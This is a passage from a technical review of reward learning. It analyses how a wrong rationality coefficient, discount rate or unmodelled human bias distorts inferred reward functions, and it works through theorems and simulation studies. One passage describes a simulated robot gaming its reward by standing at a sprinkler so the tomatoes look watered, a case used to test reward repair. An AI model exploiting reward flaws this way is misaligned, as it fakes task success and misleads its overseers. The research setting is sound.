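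No continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, passes this test for any threshold below 1 (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 3). For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with a coefficient of 1 chooses A over B 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if B is better by the same amount. These two reward functions rank the options in opposite orders, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. A smaller gap in reward makes the difference smaller still.

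Excluding short reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same amount to both options' rewards makes a reward function longer without changing behaviour. For example, rewards of 1.005 and 0.995 are still hard to tell from 0.995 and 1.005, because the gap between the options only changes from 0.01 to −0.01.

Excluding reward functions that barely affect behaviour does help. If the learner knows that the gap is at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, a person with a coefficient of 1 should choose the better option at least 62% of the time. A bias then has to shift this share by more than 12 percentage points to reverse the ranking. In sequential problems, the Boltzmann model passes the test for a small enough $\delta$ if the part of the reward that affects behaviour is neither too small nor too large. The upper limit is necessary because many different rewards lead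 to nearly deterministic behaviour when they are very large.

The lower the person's true coefficient, the more easily a bias can mislead the learner. With a reward gap of 1, a bias must shift the share of choices by 23 points to reverse the ranking if the coefficient is 1, but by only 2.5 points if it is 0.1. These figures don't depend on the coefficient the learner assumes.

### Discount rates, dynamics and the coefficient

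Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 applies the same standard to the discount rate. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, a learner whose discount rate is wrong by any amount can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is typical of two unrelated reward functions.

A variation on their example shows how this can happen. Someone with a discount rate of 0.9 can go straight to an exit with a reward of 0.5, or go through a room that gives a reward of $-90$ on entry and 100 at the next step. They value the room at $-90 + 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so they favour the exit. A learner that uses a discount rate of 0.91 infers that the exit is better by 0.5. But the true rewards make the room worth 1 at that rate, so the learner takes the wrong route even by its own discount rate. If the room's rewards were $-9,000$ and 10,000, a learner using a discount rate of 0.9001 would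 make the same mistake.

Theorem 5 is the equivalent result for transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a room worth either 100 or −100. Someone who thinks both rooms are equally likely will value the action at 0 and prefer a safe alternative worth 1. If the chance of reaching the good room is really 51%, the action is worth 2, but nothing in the person's behaviour shows this.

In both examples, large rewards cancel out under the person's assumptions but not under the learner's. Skalse and Abate's proofs use pairs of people whose canceling rewards are opposite. The two people in each pair behave identically, but their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so whatever the learner infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of those functions.

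An error of 0.0001 in the discount rate can ruin the inference, but a coefficient that is wrong by a factor of 100 leaves the policy ordering intact, because potential shaping and redistribution, the changes that behaviour can't reveal, don't depend on the coefficient. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore goes too far when it cites Skalse and Abate's earlier work as proof that a wrong behaviour model almost always produces incorrect reward functions. That is true only if a correct reward function must match the rewards exactly.

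### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures reward error. If every reward in the discounting example were a hundred times smaller, the learner would still take the wrong route but lose only 0.005. Under Hong and colleagues' squared distance, errors on this scale are minor. The STARC distance compares the loss with the difference between the best and worst policies, and here the learner loses that entire difference.

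An absolute measure makes sense if rewards have meaningful units, such as dollars, because a mistake that costs half a cent hardly matters. If the units are arbitrary, an error that looks small might still be large compared with the rewards at stake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more robust measures exist and suggest using them in future work.

They also note a similar split in statistics. In 2015, Owhadi and colleagues showed that two similar models can lead a Bayesian learner to opposite conclusions. In 2020, Sprungk showed that Bayesian inference is stable under a different measure of distance between models.

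Skalse and Abate's other objection is that the data rarely determine a single reward function. If the learner considers every reward function, potential shaping changes the parameters without changing the fit. The learner then has no unique best estimate, and the log-likelihood has no curvature in the directions of those changes, so both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions fail. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this ambiguity aside as a separate question. Their assumptions are more plausible when the learner knows most of the reward function and only has to estimate one or two parameters.

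Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and mostly unexamined. This is somewhat harsh, since Hong and colleagues explain what the condition requires and give a case where it fails. But they don't establish how often real people meet the condition, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

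Hong and colleagues' bound is also an average over data sets for the true reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate's guarantee fails if there is a single bad pair of reward functions. In the longer version of their work, Skalse and Abate concede that their proof about small changes in policy only establishes a problem for reward functions very close to zero, which may be rare. They suggest studying robustness on a set of likely reward functions instead. If the true reward function probably belongs to that set and the model is robust on it, the learner will probably be right.

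A learner's preference for simple explanations may not help much. If two people with opposite hidden rewards behave identically, no rule for choosing between explanations can identify both rewards correctly. The preference could still help in practice if people's rewards are usually simple, because huge positive and negative rewards that almost exactly cancel would then be uncommon.

### Tests with biased people

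Hong and colleagues tested how reward error grows in practice, starting with three 8-by-4 grids. In each grid, the person can head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and must avoid lava. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates from the exact frequencies of the person's actions.

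Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too often. Others were impatient and stopped at the waypoint too often. The learner assumed neither bias. Its reward error grew with the weighted divergence, but less than proportionally. The divergence predicted this error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

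The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. The simulated players either underestimated the power needed to move sideways or hadn't finished learning the game. Again, the reward error was small when the divergence was small.

Finally, 10 people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy. The reward error shrank as the human share grew, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

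This is a fairly easy test. Pooling the recordings hides differences between the players, and each new model in the series moves directly towards the right answer. A researcher who corrects a model one bias at a time can't be sure each correction will do the same. The learner also had only one number to infer in every experiment, which rules out most of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on.

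Hong and colleagues varied people's biases but not the rationality coefficient, which in the grids was always 1 for both the person and the learner. A wrong coefficient would have mattered there, because the learner takes the waypoint's value of 1 as given, like the known cost in the detour example.

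## What do simulations with a known coefficient show?

Other researchers have run the opposite test to Hong and colleagues. They simulate people who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and give the learner the wrong coefficient. In the most informative designs, two learners get equally noisy data, but only one is given the true coefficient. Any consistent difference in their regret then comes from the wrong coefficient.

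### Learning from five pieces of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind. Their simulated people deal with 10-by-10 grids in which each tile has one of four colours. The reward function gives each colour a value, and an attempt ends when it reaches the bottom-right corner. The people give one of three types of feedback:

- In a demonstration, the person moves through the grid and chooses each step with the Boltzmann formula.
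- In a comparison, the person picks one of two finished attempts, each valued at the total reward it collected.
- In an emergency stop, the person sees the route the robot plans to take and chooses when to halt it. Each possible stopping time is an option, valued at the reward collected by then.

Ghosal and colleagues compared three versions of a reward learner. Each version calculates an exact posterior over 1,000 reward functions from five pieces of feedback of one type, then follows the best policy for the average reward function in that posterior. The default learner always uses a rationality coefficient of 1, and the oracle learner uses the true value. The fitted learner first estimates the coefficient from 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four reward functions that the experimenter supplies.

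The researchers measured regret on a scale set by the best policy and a random one:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $J$ is a policy's expected return under the true reward function. If the best policy earns 10, a random one earns 2 and the learned one earns 8, the regret is 0.25.

When the simulated people chose very noisily, the default learner had much higher regret than the oracle, and the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle. When the people were more reliable than the default learner assumed, all three had similar regret. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that overestimating the coefficient does more harm than underestimating it.

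The fitted learner was given a lot of feedback for calibration, four times as much as for learning the reward. Ghosal and colleagues report average errors of only 0.05 to 0.06 in the fitted coefficients. This is surprisingly precise, because 20 comparisons, even well-chosen ones, should leave a typical error of about a third of the coefficient's value. The reported averages may come mostly from small coefficients, or overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out. Either way, the fitted learner's low regret suggests that modest errors in the coefficient do little harm.

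Kaufmann and colleagues write that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward function, but the rewards in these simulations have a fixed size, so estimating it without one would in principle be possible.

### Why the error didn't cancel

The fixed size is also why Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't cover the default learner. The squares of the four colour values always add up to 1, so the learner can't rescale them to offset its error.

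A learner that assumes the wrong coefficient can sometimes still fit a person's comparisons perfectly, but the values it learns can make the robot behave worse. Suppose the person's coefficient is 0.1, the learner assumes 1, the true colour values are 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, and both attempts in every comparison last equally long. Adding the same amount to every colour then has no effect on the person's choices. The learner can therefore shrink the values to 0.08, 0.06, 0 and 0 and add 0.46 to each, which gives 0.54, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.46. These values have the required size and fit the choices perfectly, but they make every tile attractive, so the robot may wander over worthless tiles instead of finishing. Subtracting 0.53 from each shrunken value fits equally well but makes every tile unpleasant, so the robot may hurry to the corner and skip the valuable colours.

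The model of demonstrations has another feature that stops the error from cancelling. Ghosal and colleagues use soft Q-values, which include a bonus for randomness in later choices. In the usual version, this bonus has a weight of $1/\beta$, so it shrinks and grows together with the rewards. In their published formula the weight is always 1:

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right].$$

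Here $\pi_\beta$ is the person's policy and $V^{\text{soft}}(s)$ is the value of state $s$. The bonus has a fixed size, so it acts like the known cost in the detour example. A wrong coefficient can therefore reverse a ranking even if the learner considers every reward function and has unlimited data.

For example, suppose a left-hand door leads to a room with one action, and a right-hand door leads to a room with two equally good actions. The two actions give the right-hand room a bonus of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and its reward is also higher by 1. Ignoring discounting, a person with a coefficient of 0.1 goes right 54% of the time. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 1 would expect the person to go right 67% of the time because of the bonus alone. Since the person goes right only 54% of the time, the learner infers that the left-hand room has the higher reward, by 0.52.

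This learner misranks the rooms whenever the right-hand room is better by less than about 6.2. If the person's coefficient is 10 instead, the learner misranks them only when the left-hand room is better by less than about 0.62. So if the simulations follow the published formula, overestimating the coefficient tenfold reverses rankings over a much wider range than underestimating it tenfold. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, because comparisons and stops involve no such bonus and the default learner did badly with them too.

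Underestimation may also have cost little because of the way the learner acts. If $\hat\beta$ is very low, the probability of each comparison is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat\beta\,\theta\cdot d\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of colour values and $d$ lists how many more steps the chosen attempt spent on each colour than the rejected one did. Suppose the candidate reward functions cover all directions evenly. After five comparisons, the average reward function is then proportional to the sum of the five lists $d$. The learner is in effect counting how often people favoured each colour. Lowering $\hat\beta$ further shortens the average but doesn't change its direction, so the learner's policy stays the same. A learner with a high coefficient, by contrast, may nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistaken choice.

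Underestimation did do harm on another measure, the squared distance between the learned colour values and the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that the default learner did worse than the others on this measure, even with reliable people. They suggest that the learned values differ from the true ones by a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Another likely reason is that the average is too short. If it points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, the squared distance is 0.25 even though the learner picks the best policy.

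### Is it safer to underestimate?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err toward a low coefficient, but this experiment supports the advice only indirectly. The default learner assumed a coefficient of 1 for everyone, so it overestimated the coefficient only for noisy people and underestimated it only for reliable ones. Five choices by a very reliable person contain few mistakes, so a learner will do well with almost any reasonable coefficient. To choose a coefficient, a designer needs to know how low and high values compare for the same person.

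Jeon and colleagues ran a small experiment that does hold the person fixed. A robot crosses a grid that contains lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. The choice between the two is also evidence of what the person wants. In one layout, every possible correction leads through lava, so switching the robot off suggests that the person wants it to avoid lava. A separate coefficient describes how reliably the person picks the better type of feedback. Jeon and colleagues set its true value to 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, tried assumed values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions.

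When the true coefficient was 0, the person picked the type of feedback at random. Learners that assumed a different coefficient had beliefs far from the correct ones and high regret. At the other three true values, assuming the wrong coefficient barely changed the learner's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the choice of feedback type is safer if people are bad at making it. The result fits the advice to err low, but mainly in the extreme case where the person's choice carries no information.

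Oddly, the learner with the correct coefficient didn't always have the lowest regret. This may be because Jeon and colleagues calculated regret for a learner that draws one reward function at random from its posterior and acts on it. Overconfidence can help such a learner because, as in the earlier two-option example, it can raise the average probability the learner gives to the true reward function.

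Bajgar and colleagues ran a fuller test in 2026. They chose four coefficients that produce distinct behaviour in gridworlds, ranging from random actions to optimal ones. They trained their learner with each of the four assumed coefficients on demonstrations from each of the four kinds of expert, which gives 16 combinations. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

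With little data, the learner did best when it underestimated the expert's rationality. As the number of demonstrations grew, the coefficient explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slight underestimation appeared better than overestimation. Because the design tests different assumptions about the same expert, it supports the advice to err on the low side more directly than Ghosal and colleagues' experiment does.

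However, Bajgar and colleagues measured predictions, not policy loss. They compared the probability that the learner gives to the best action with the probability that the expert gives to it. Suppose an expert takes the best of two actions 88% of the time, and the learner gives that action a probability of only 51%. The learner does badly on this measure, but if it always takes the more probable action, it still chooses the best one and has no policy loss.

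Which error looks worse also depends on how such a measure is defined. Bajgar and colleagues describe theirs both as a difference in probability and as a difference in log probability, and these can rank the errors in opposite orders. The table shows this for the two-option example with five choices and a true coefficient of 0.5. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the right answer, so it heavily penalises being confident and wrong.

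| Assumed coefficient | Average probability given to the right answer | Average log loss (lower is better) | How often the learner picks the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.64 | 28% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 62% | 0.56 | 28% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 1.14 | 28% |

The learner that overestimates the coefficient fivefold scores best on average probability, but its log loss is much worse than that of the learner that underestimates the coefficient fivefold. All three learners make equally good decisions.

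The prior may explain why underestimation helped most when data were scarce. In their gridworld experiments, Bajgar and colleagues give each state's reward a normal prior with a mean of −1. Halving the assumed coefficient has the same effect on predictions as halving every reward in the prior. A learner with a low coefficient therefore starts out as if the options differed little in reward, and it predicts nearly even choices until it has enough evidence to the contrary. This keeps it from inferring too much from a single demonstration.

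### Noisier answers or a wrong assumption?

An experiment without an oracle learner can't show how much of the harm comes from the wrong coefficient. One example is *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which tests a method that learns a correction to a designer's handwritten reward function from people's comparisons. In one test, a robot has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but it can exploit a flaw in the designer's reward function because the tomatoes look watered whenever the robot stands at a sprinkler.

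Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulate people who compare pairs of complete attempts. They divide the difference in reward by a temperature $T$ before applying the logistic formula, so the true coefficient is $1/T$. The learner always assumes a coefficient of 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on the returns of the robot's policy, but raising it to 2 lowered them.

Doubling the temperature makes the answers less accurate, so people who ranked a pair of attempts correctly 90% of the time now do so only 75% of the time. It also makes the learner overestimate the coefficient by a factor of two. Since no learner in the experiment knew the true temperature, the results don't separate these two effects.

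A rough calculation suggests that the noise alone could do considerable harm. If people rank a pair correctly with probability $p$, each answer provides an amount of information about the size of the reward gap equal to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}.$$

This is the Fisher information, which is inversely proportional to the variance of a good estimate. When the temperature doubles, it falls from 0.09 to 0.047 for the pair above, and by three quarters for two attempts of almost equal value. So for pairs like these, even a learner that knew the temperature would need about two to four times as many answers to estimate the gap equally well. At a temperature of 1.1, it would need at most 21% more.

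The wrong assumption might still add to the damage. The learner's correction can take almost any form, so in principle it could cancel the error by halving all the rewards. But the training method penalises corrections to attempts that the designer's reward function seems to value correctly. It also favours lowering the value of a bad attempt over raising the value of a good one.

Suppose an attempt that waters the tomatoes is worth 10, and the designer's reward function values it correctly. An attempt that exploits the sprinkler is worth 6, but the designer's reward function gives it 12. If people's temperature is 2, they prefer the honest attempt 88% of the time. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 infers that the two attempts differ by 2, when they actually differ by 4. If it keeps the honest attempt at 10, it lowers the sprinkler attempt only to 8 and wrongly ranks it above a third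 attempt that is worth 7. If people's temperature were 1.1, the same learner would lower the sprinkler attempt to about 6.4 and get the order right.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken these penalties as training goes on, which should reduce the distortion. To measure what remains, they would have to train another learner on the same answers with the correct temperature.

### Choosing what to ask

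In the cases so far, the learner does not choose what feedback it gets. Many learners choose their questions, and the assumed coefficient then affects what they ask as well as how they interpret the answers.

A common method is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain. If $H$ is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward function $r$, and $c$ is the person's answer, the expected gain is

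$$H\big(P(r)\big) - \mathbb{E}_c\left[H\big(P(r \mid c)\big)\right].$$

Before it sees the answer, the learner uses the Boltzmann formula with its assumed coefficient to predict how likely each answer is and how much it would learn from each. A learner that thinks A and B are equally likely to be better by 1, and assumes a coefficient of 5, expects one choice to provide 0.94 bits of information. If the person's coefficient is really 0.5, even a learner that interprets the choice correctly gains only 0.04 bits on average.

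The coefficient also affects which type of feedback is most useful. In earlier simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons in 25-by-25 grids. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. But the learner treated each piece of feedback as a strict constraint on the reward function, which makes sense only if people never make mistakes.

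Ghosal and colleagues gave people the same coefficient for all types of feedback and calculated the information gain of the best question of each type. Demonstrations provided the most information when people were very reliable, but comparisons provided more when people were noisy. The second result is surprising because a demonstration is a choice among many more options than a comparison.

The paper explains the result with a toy example. In a small version of it, with slightly simplified rewards, a person cares about one of two issues and is either for or against it. The learner assigns equal probability to the four possibilities, so it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Each issue has one strong proposal and ten mild ones on each side. A strong proposal on the issue the person cares about is worth 1 if they agree with it and −1 if they don't. A mild one is worth 0.2 or −0.2. Proposals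 on the other issue are worth 0.

In a demonstration, the person picks any of the 44 proposals. In a comparison, they choose between the two strong proposals on one issue. The table gives the average information gain for a learner that knows the person's coefficient.

| Person's coefficient | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 10 | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

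A person with a coefficient of 1 usually gives an uninformative demonstration, because 40 of the 44 proposals are mild and the person picks one of these 89% of the time. A comparison leaves out the mild proposals, so the answer is more informative. More than 99% of the time, a person with a coefficient of 10 picks the strong proposal they agree with, which identifies both the issue they care about and their side. A comparison is then less useful than a demonstration, because half the time it concerns an issue the person doesn't care about. Demonstrations become more useful than comparisons at a coefficient between 2.5 and 3. In Ghosal and colleagues' version, which uses different numbers, this happens at about 1.

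Overestimating and underestimating the coefficient both lead the learner to ask bad questions. A learner that assumes 10 when the true coefficient is 1 asks for a demonstration, although a comparison would be about five times as informative. A learner that assumes 1 when the true coefficient is 10 asks for a comparison and gets only a quarter of the information it could have had. The advice to err low therefore doesn't apply to learners that choose their own questions.

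Overestimating the coefficient also makes the learner overconfident after the person answers. If the person with a coefficient of 1 picks a strong proposal, a learner that assumes 10 puts the probability that they hold the matching view close to 100%, when it is only 53%.

The ratio between coefficients can be enough to rank options correctly, but the learner needs their actual values to choose questions. Here the two types of feedback have the same coefficient, so their ratio is 1, but which question is better still depends on the coefficient's value.

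### Correcting the questions or the interpretation

Ghosal and colleagues tested which of these two roles matters more by comparing learners that used the correct coefficients for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. They found that the more important role depends on how the true coefficients compare with the assumed one, and on which type of feedback people give most reliably.

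| True coefficients | What the default learner assumes | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | 1 for every type | Mainly choosing questions |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 for every type | Mainly interpreting answers |
| Comparisons highest, every type below the assumed value | The same high value for every type | Both |

When people were good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations, the learner needed the correct coefficients to know that it should ask for comparisons. Once it asked for them, it could interpret the answers with a coefficient of 1 and still do fairly well, because 1 underestimates the true value of 10. Interpreting answers correctly helps much less if the learner asks the wrong questions, because it can't recover information that the answers don't contain. In the toy example, a demonstration by someone with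 a coefficient of 0.1 provides only about 0.0005 bits, roughly a thousandth of what a comparison provides at a coefficient of 10.

When demonstrations were the most reliable type of feedback, the default learner already asked mostly for demonstrations, so correcting its choice of questions changed little. But it interpreted the demonstrations with a coefficient of 10 when the true value was 1, and correcting the coefficient made a large difference.

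These two cases differ in both the best type of feedback and the direction of the error, and the remaining case helps to separate these two factors. Comparisons were again the most reliable type, as in the first row of the table, but the default learner now overestimated every coefficient. Choosing the right questions was still very important, because the learner had to discover that it should ask for comparisons. Interpreting the answers correctly mattered more than when the learner underestimated the reliability of comparisons. The best type of feedback thus seems to determine how much a learner gains from better questions, while the direction of the error affects how much it gains from better interpretation.

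## Does adjusting the coefficient help when people are biased?

Real people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones like those simulated in the previous section. For instance, the Lunar Lander players whom Hong and colleagues recorded tended to misjudge gravity. No value of the rationality coefficient describes such people exactly, but using the value that fits them best may keep a learner from inferring too much from their mistakes.

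### What a fitted coefficient can represent

Suppose a person can have 1 point now or a larger reward at the next step. The correct discount rate is 0.9, but this person is impatient and plans with 0.6. They choose with a coefficient of 1, based on the values they perceive. The last column gives the coefficient that would make an unbiased person wait as often as this one does.

| Later reward | True advantage of waiting | Advantage the person perceives | How often they wait | Matching coefficient |
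|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35 | −0.1 | 48% | None above 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.57 |

When the later reward is large, impatience only weakens the person's preference for waiting, and a lower coefficient can reproduce this effect. But when the later reward is 1.5, impatience reverses the preference, which no positive coefficient can represent because a Boltzmann-rational person is always more likely to choose the better option. In the rows where a coefficient matches, its value depends on the reward, so a coefficient fitted to one reward function may be wrong for another.

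A fitted coefficient also averages over different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a learner fits the coefficient to choices with a known reward function $r$. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_i r(c_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat\beta}\left[r(c)\right],$$

where $c_i$ is the person's choice on occasion $i$ and the right-hand side is the reward the model expects them to earn. The best-fitting coefficient therefore matches the total reward the person earned, but not necessarily which mistakes they made.

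For example, suppose two people choose whether to take each of two features, both worth 1. One person takes each feature 73% of the time. The other pays attention only to the first feature, taking it 96% of the time and the second 50%. Both earn the same average reward, so both get a fitted coefficient of about 1. If the learner uses this coefficient to infer the second person's values, it estimates that the first feature is worth 3.2 and the second 0.

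### Simulations with three biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well a fitted coefficient copes with bias in the coloured grids described earlier. They changed how the simulated people calculated the value of each action, then had them choose with a coefficient of 1 according to those mistaken values. There were three biases:

- Myopic people use a discount rate that is too low.
- People with an extremal bias care too much about the most intense moments. At the far end of the scale, they maximise the highest single reward on a route instead of the total, so they prefer one tile worth 0.8 to two tiles worth 0.5 each.
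- Optimistic people overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimistic people underestimate it. The model multiplies the probability of each outcome by $\exp(\tau \times \text{value})$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Positive values of $\tau$ represent optimism and negative values represent pessimism.

The default and fitted learners worked as before, but the oracle learner now had the exact model of the bias, which is much more information than the best coefficient.

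With demonstrations, fitting the coefficient reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but often left a large gap between the fitted learner and the oracle. For optimism and pessimism, the fitted learner did no better than the default, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger. Ghosal and colleagues also combined moderate myopia with moderate extremal bias. In that case, regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 for the default learner, 0.11 ± 0.08 for the fitted learner and 0.05 ± 0.10 for the oracle. The uncertainties are too large to distinguish the fitted learner from the oracle.

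The default learner did badly even though its coefficient of 1 matched the one the simulated people used. As the table above shows, an impatient person can look noisier than they are to a learner that uses the correct discount rate, so a coefficient of 1 in effect overestimated their rationality. A further test with myopic people fits this explanation. Lowering the default to 0.5 brought the learner closer to the other two, while raising it to 5 made it worse.

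The type of feedback also mattered. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopic comparisons by discounting the later rewards in each attempt. Even the oracle recovered the reward function well only over a narrower range of discount rates, but fitting helped substantially within that range. Fitting made no significant difference with emergency stops. Misjudging chance events shouldn't affect comparisons of finished attempts, because the person already knows what happened. When someone is known to be too optimistic, a learner could therefore collect comparisons from them instead of trying to correct their demonstrations.

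Optimism is hard to represent with one coefficient because it affects only some choices. Suppose someone with $\tau = 1$ can accept a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 1 and an 80% chance of losing 1, or decline it and get 0. They think the chance of winning is 65%, so they accept the gamble 57% of the time, although it loses 0.6 on average. When the outcomes are guaranteed, the same person chooses exactly as a coefficient of 1 predicts. The fitted coefficient would therefore depend mainly on how many gambles the calibration questions contained.

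### Why a good fit isn't enough

To explain these results, Ghosal and colleagues calculated what a learner with unlimited demonstrations would infer. They fitted the coefficient separately for each reward function and measured how much it varied. A coefficient that stays about the same across reward functions should carry over from the calibration rewards to the person's real ones. The fitted coefficient varied little for myopia and more for optimism.

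They then took a biased person with a particular reward function and used KL divergence to compare that person's policy with the Boltzmann policies for many other reward functions. Some of these policies came very close to the biased one when the bias was myopia, but none did when it was very strong optimism or pessimism, with $\tau$ at 40 or −40.

These two measures aren't enough to tell whether fitting will work. With a discount rate of 0.1, the coefficient barely varied and the fit was almost perfect, yet the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle because nearly every reward function fitted equally well. If many policies are very close to the biased person's policy, they must also be close to one another, so a few demonstrations can't tell the learner which reward function is right.

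Extremal bias gave a similar result. The coefficient varied little at every strength of the bias, and the fitted learner performed worse than the oracle at some of the strengths where it varied least. The fitted learner performed about as well as the oracle when the divergences were widely spread, meaning that some reward functions explained the behaviour much better than others.

Even a spread of divergences doesn't guarantee that the best-fitting reward function is the true one. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 2 points later, a person whose discount rate is 0.4 values the later reward at 0.8 and waits 45% of the time. A learner that knows the immediate reward is 1, and assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1, can match this share exactly by concluding that the later reward is 0.89. It then wrongly recommends taking the point now. Other positive coefficients give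 different estimates, but all are below 1.11, so the recommendation stays wrong.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes a demonstrator who is more random than expected from one who is mistaken about the task's objective, a mistake that changing the coefficient can't correct.

### Modelling the bias itself

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew a person's bias with learners that always assumed Boltzmann choice with a coefficient of 10. They simulated biases including myopia, optimism, extremal bias and the illusion of control, in which people underestimate the role of chance.

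The first test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and measured the log loss of the learner's beliefs about the reward function. Using the wrong model of the person increased the log loss far more than changing the person's bias did when the learner knew the bias. The learner that assumed Boltzmann choice sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice also did great harm in a simulated driving task, in which a car merges into a lane between two slower cars.

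A small gridworld with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, shows how this happens. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice also assumes the person considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a person chooses between two destinations. The top reward is 4 and six steps away, the bottom reward is 1 and three steps away, and the discount rate is 0.99. The top is then worth 3.80 and the bottom 0.98. With a coefficient of 10, the learner calculates that a person with the true rewards would choose the bottom less than once in a trillion times, so seeing that choice once almost rules out the true rewards.

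With a coefficient of 0.25, this probability rises to 33%. But if the rewards were reversed, with 4 at the bottom and 1 at the top, it would be 68%. Each demonstration therefore still roughly doubles the odds in favour of the reversed rewards, and after ten identical demonstrations the evidence favours them by about 1,300 to 1. A lower coefficient delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it, because a myopic person makes the same choice every time. A learner that accounted for the myopia would infer only that the bottom reward is above 0, and would remain uncertain about the top one.

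Chan and colleagues never adjusted the coefficient, so their experiments don't show how much of the damage a better value would have prevented. A value of 10 is risky when people are biased, and log loss penalizes overconfidence especially heavily. A learner that could lower its coefficient as far as 0 could at least match its prior. The comparison is strong evidence against confidently assuming Boltzmann choice, but weaker evidence against using a fitted coefficient.

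They also found that, in many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The same was true when the learner confused two forms of myopia, a low discount rate and a limited number of planning steps. Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inference, but their proof concerns the worst case, while these results are averages over particular simulated problems.

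A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In the driving task, Chan and colleagues used four equally likely reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Their behaviour gave the learner about 0.7 nats of information, half of what it needed to identify the reward function, but a learner that treated the behaviour as noise would lose that information.

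Learning the bias is itself difficult. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what drivers tend to overlook. In one of their grids, drivers gain 100 points for reaching a goal and lose 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice makes them slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver who overlooks the ice risks hitting a parked car, and a standard learner could wrongly infer that the driver doesn't mind the collision.

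Banerjee and colleagues avoid this mistake because their method is given the reward function and only has to infer the bias. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers, each with 125 recorded trips. It was better at detecting a tendency to overlook traffic cones, which carry a penalty of only 10 when hit, than a tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for ignoring a parked car is so large that drivers in this model usually notice it despite their bias, so the bias rarely shows in their behaviour. Fitting a coefficient in a calibration phase also requires a known reward function, but it estimates only one number.

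### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions, one at a time, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Because the researchers had shown each reward function on the screen, they could compare it with what the learner inferred.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and if the person didn't press a key in time, their marker kept moving in the same direction. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both routes, along with a count of how long each route spent on every colour.

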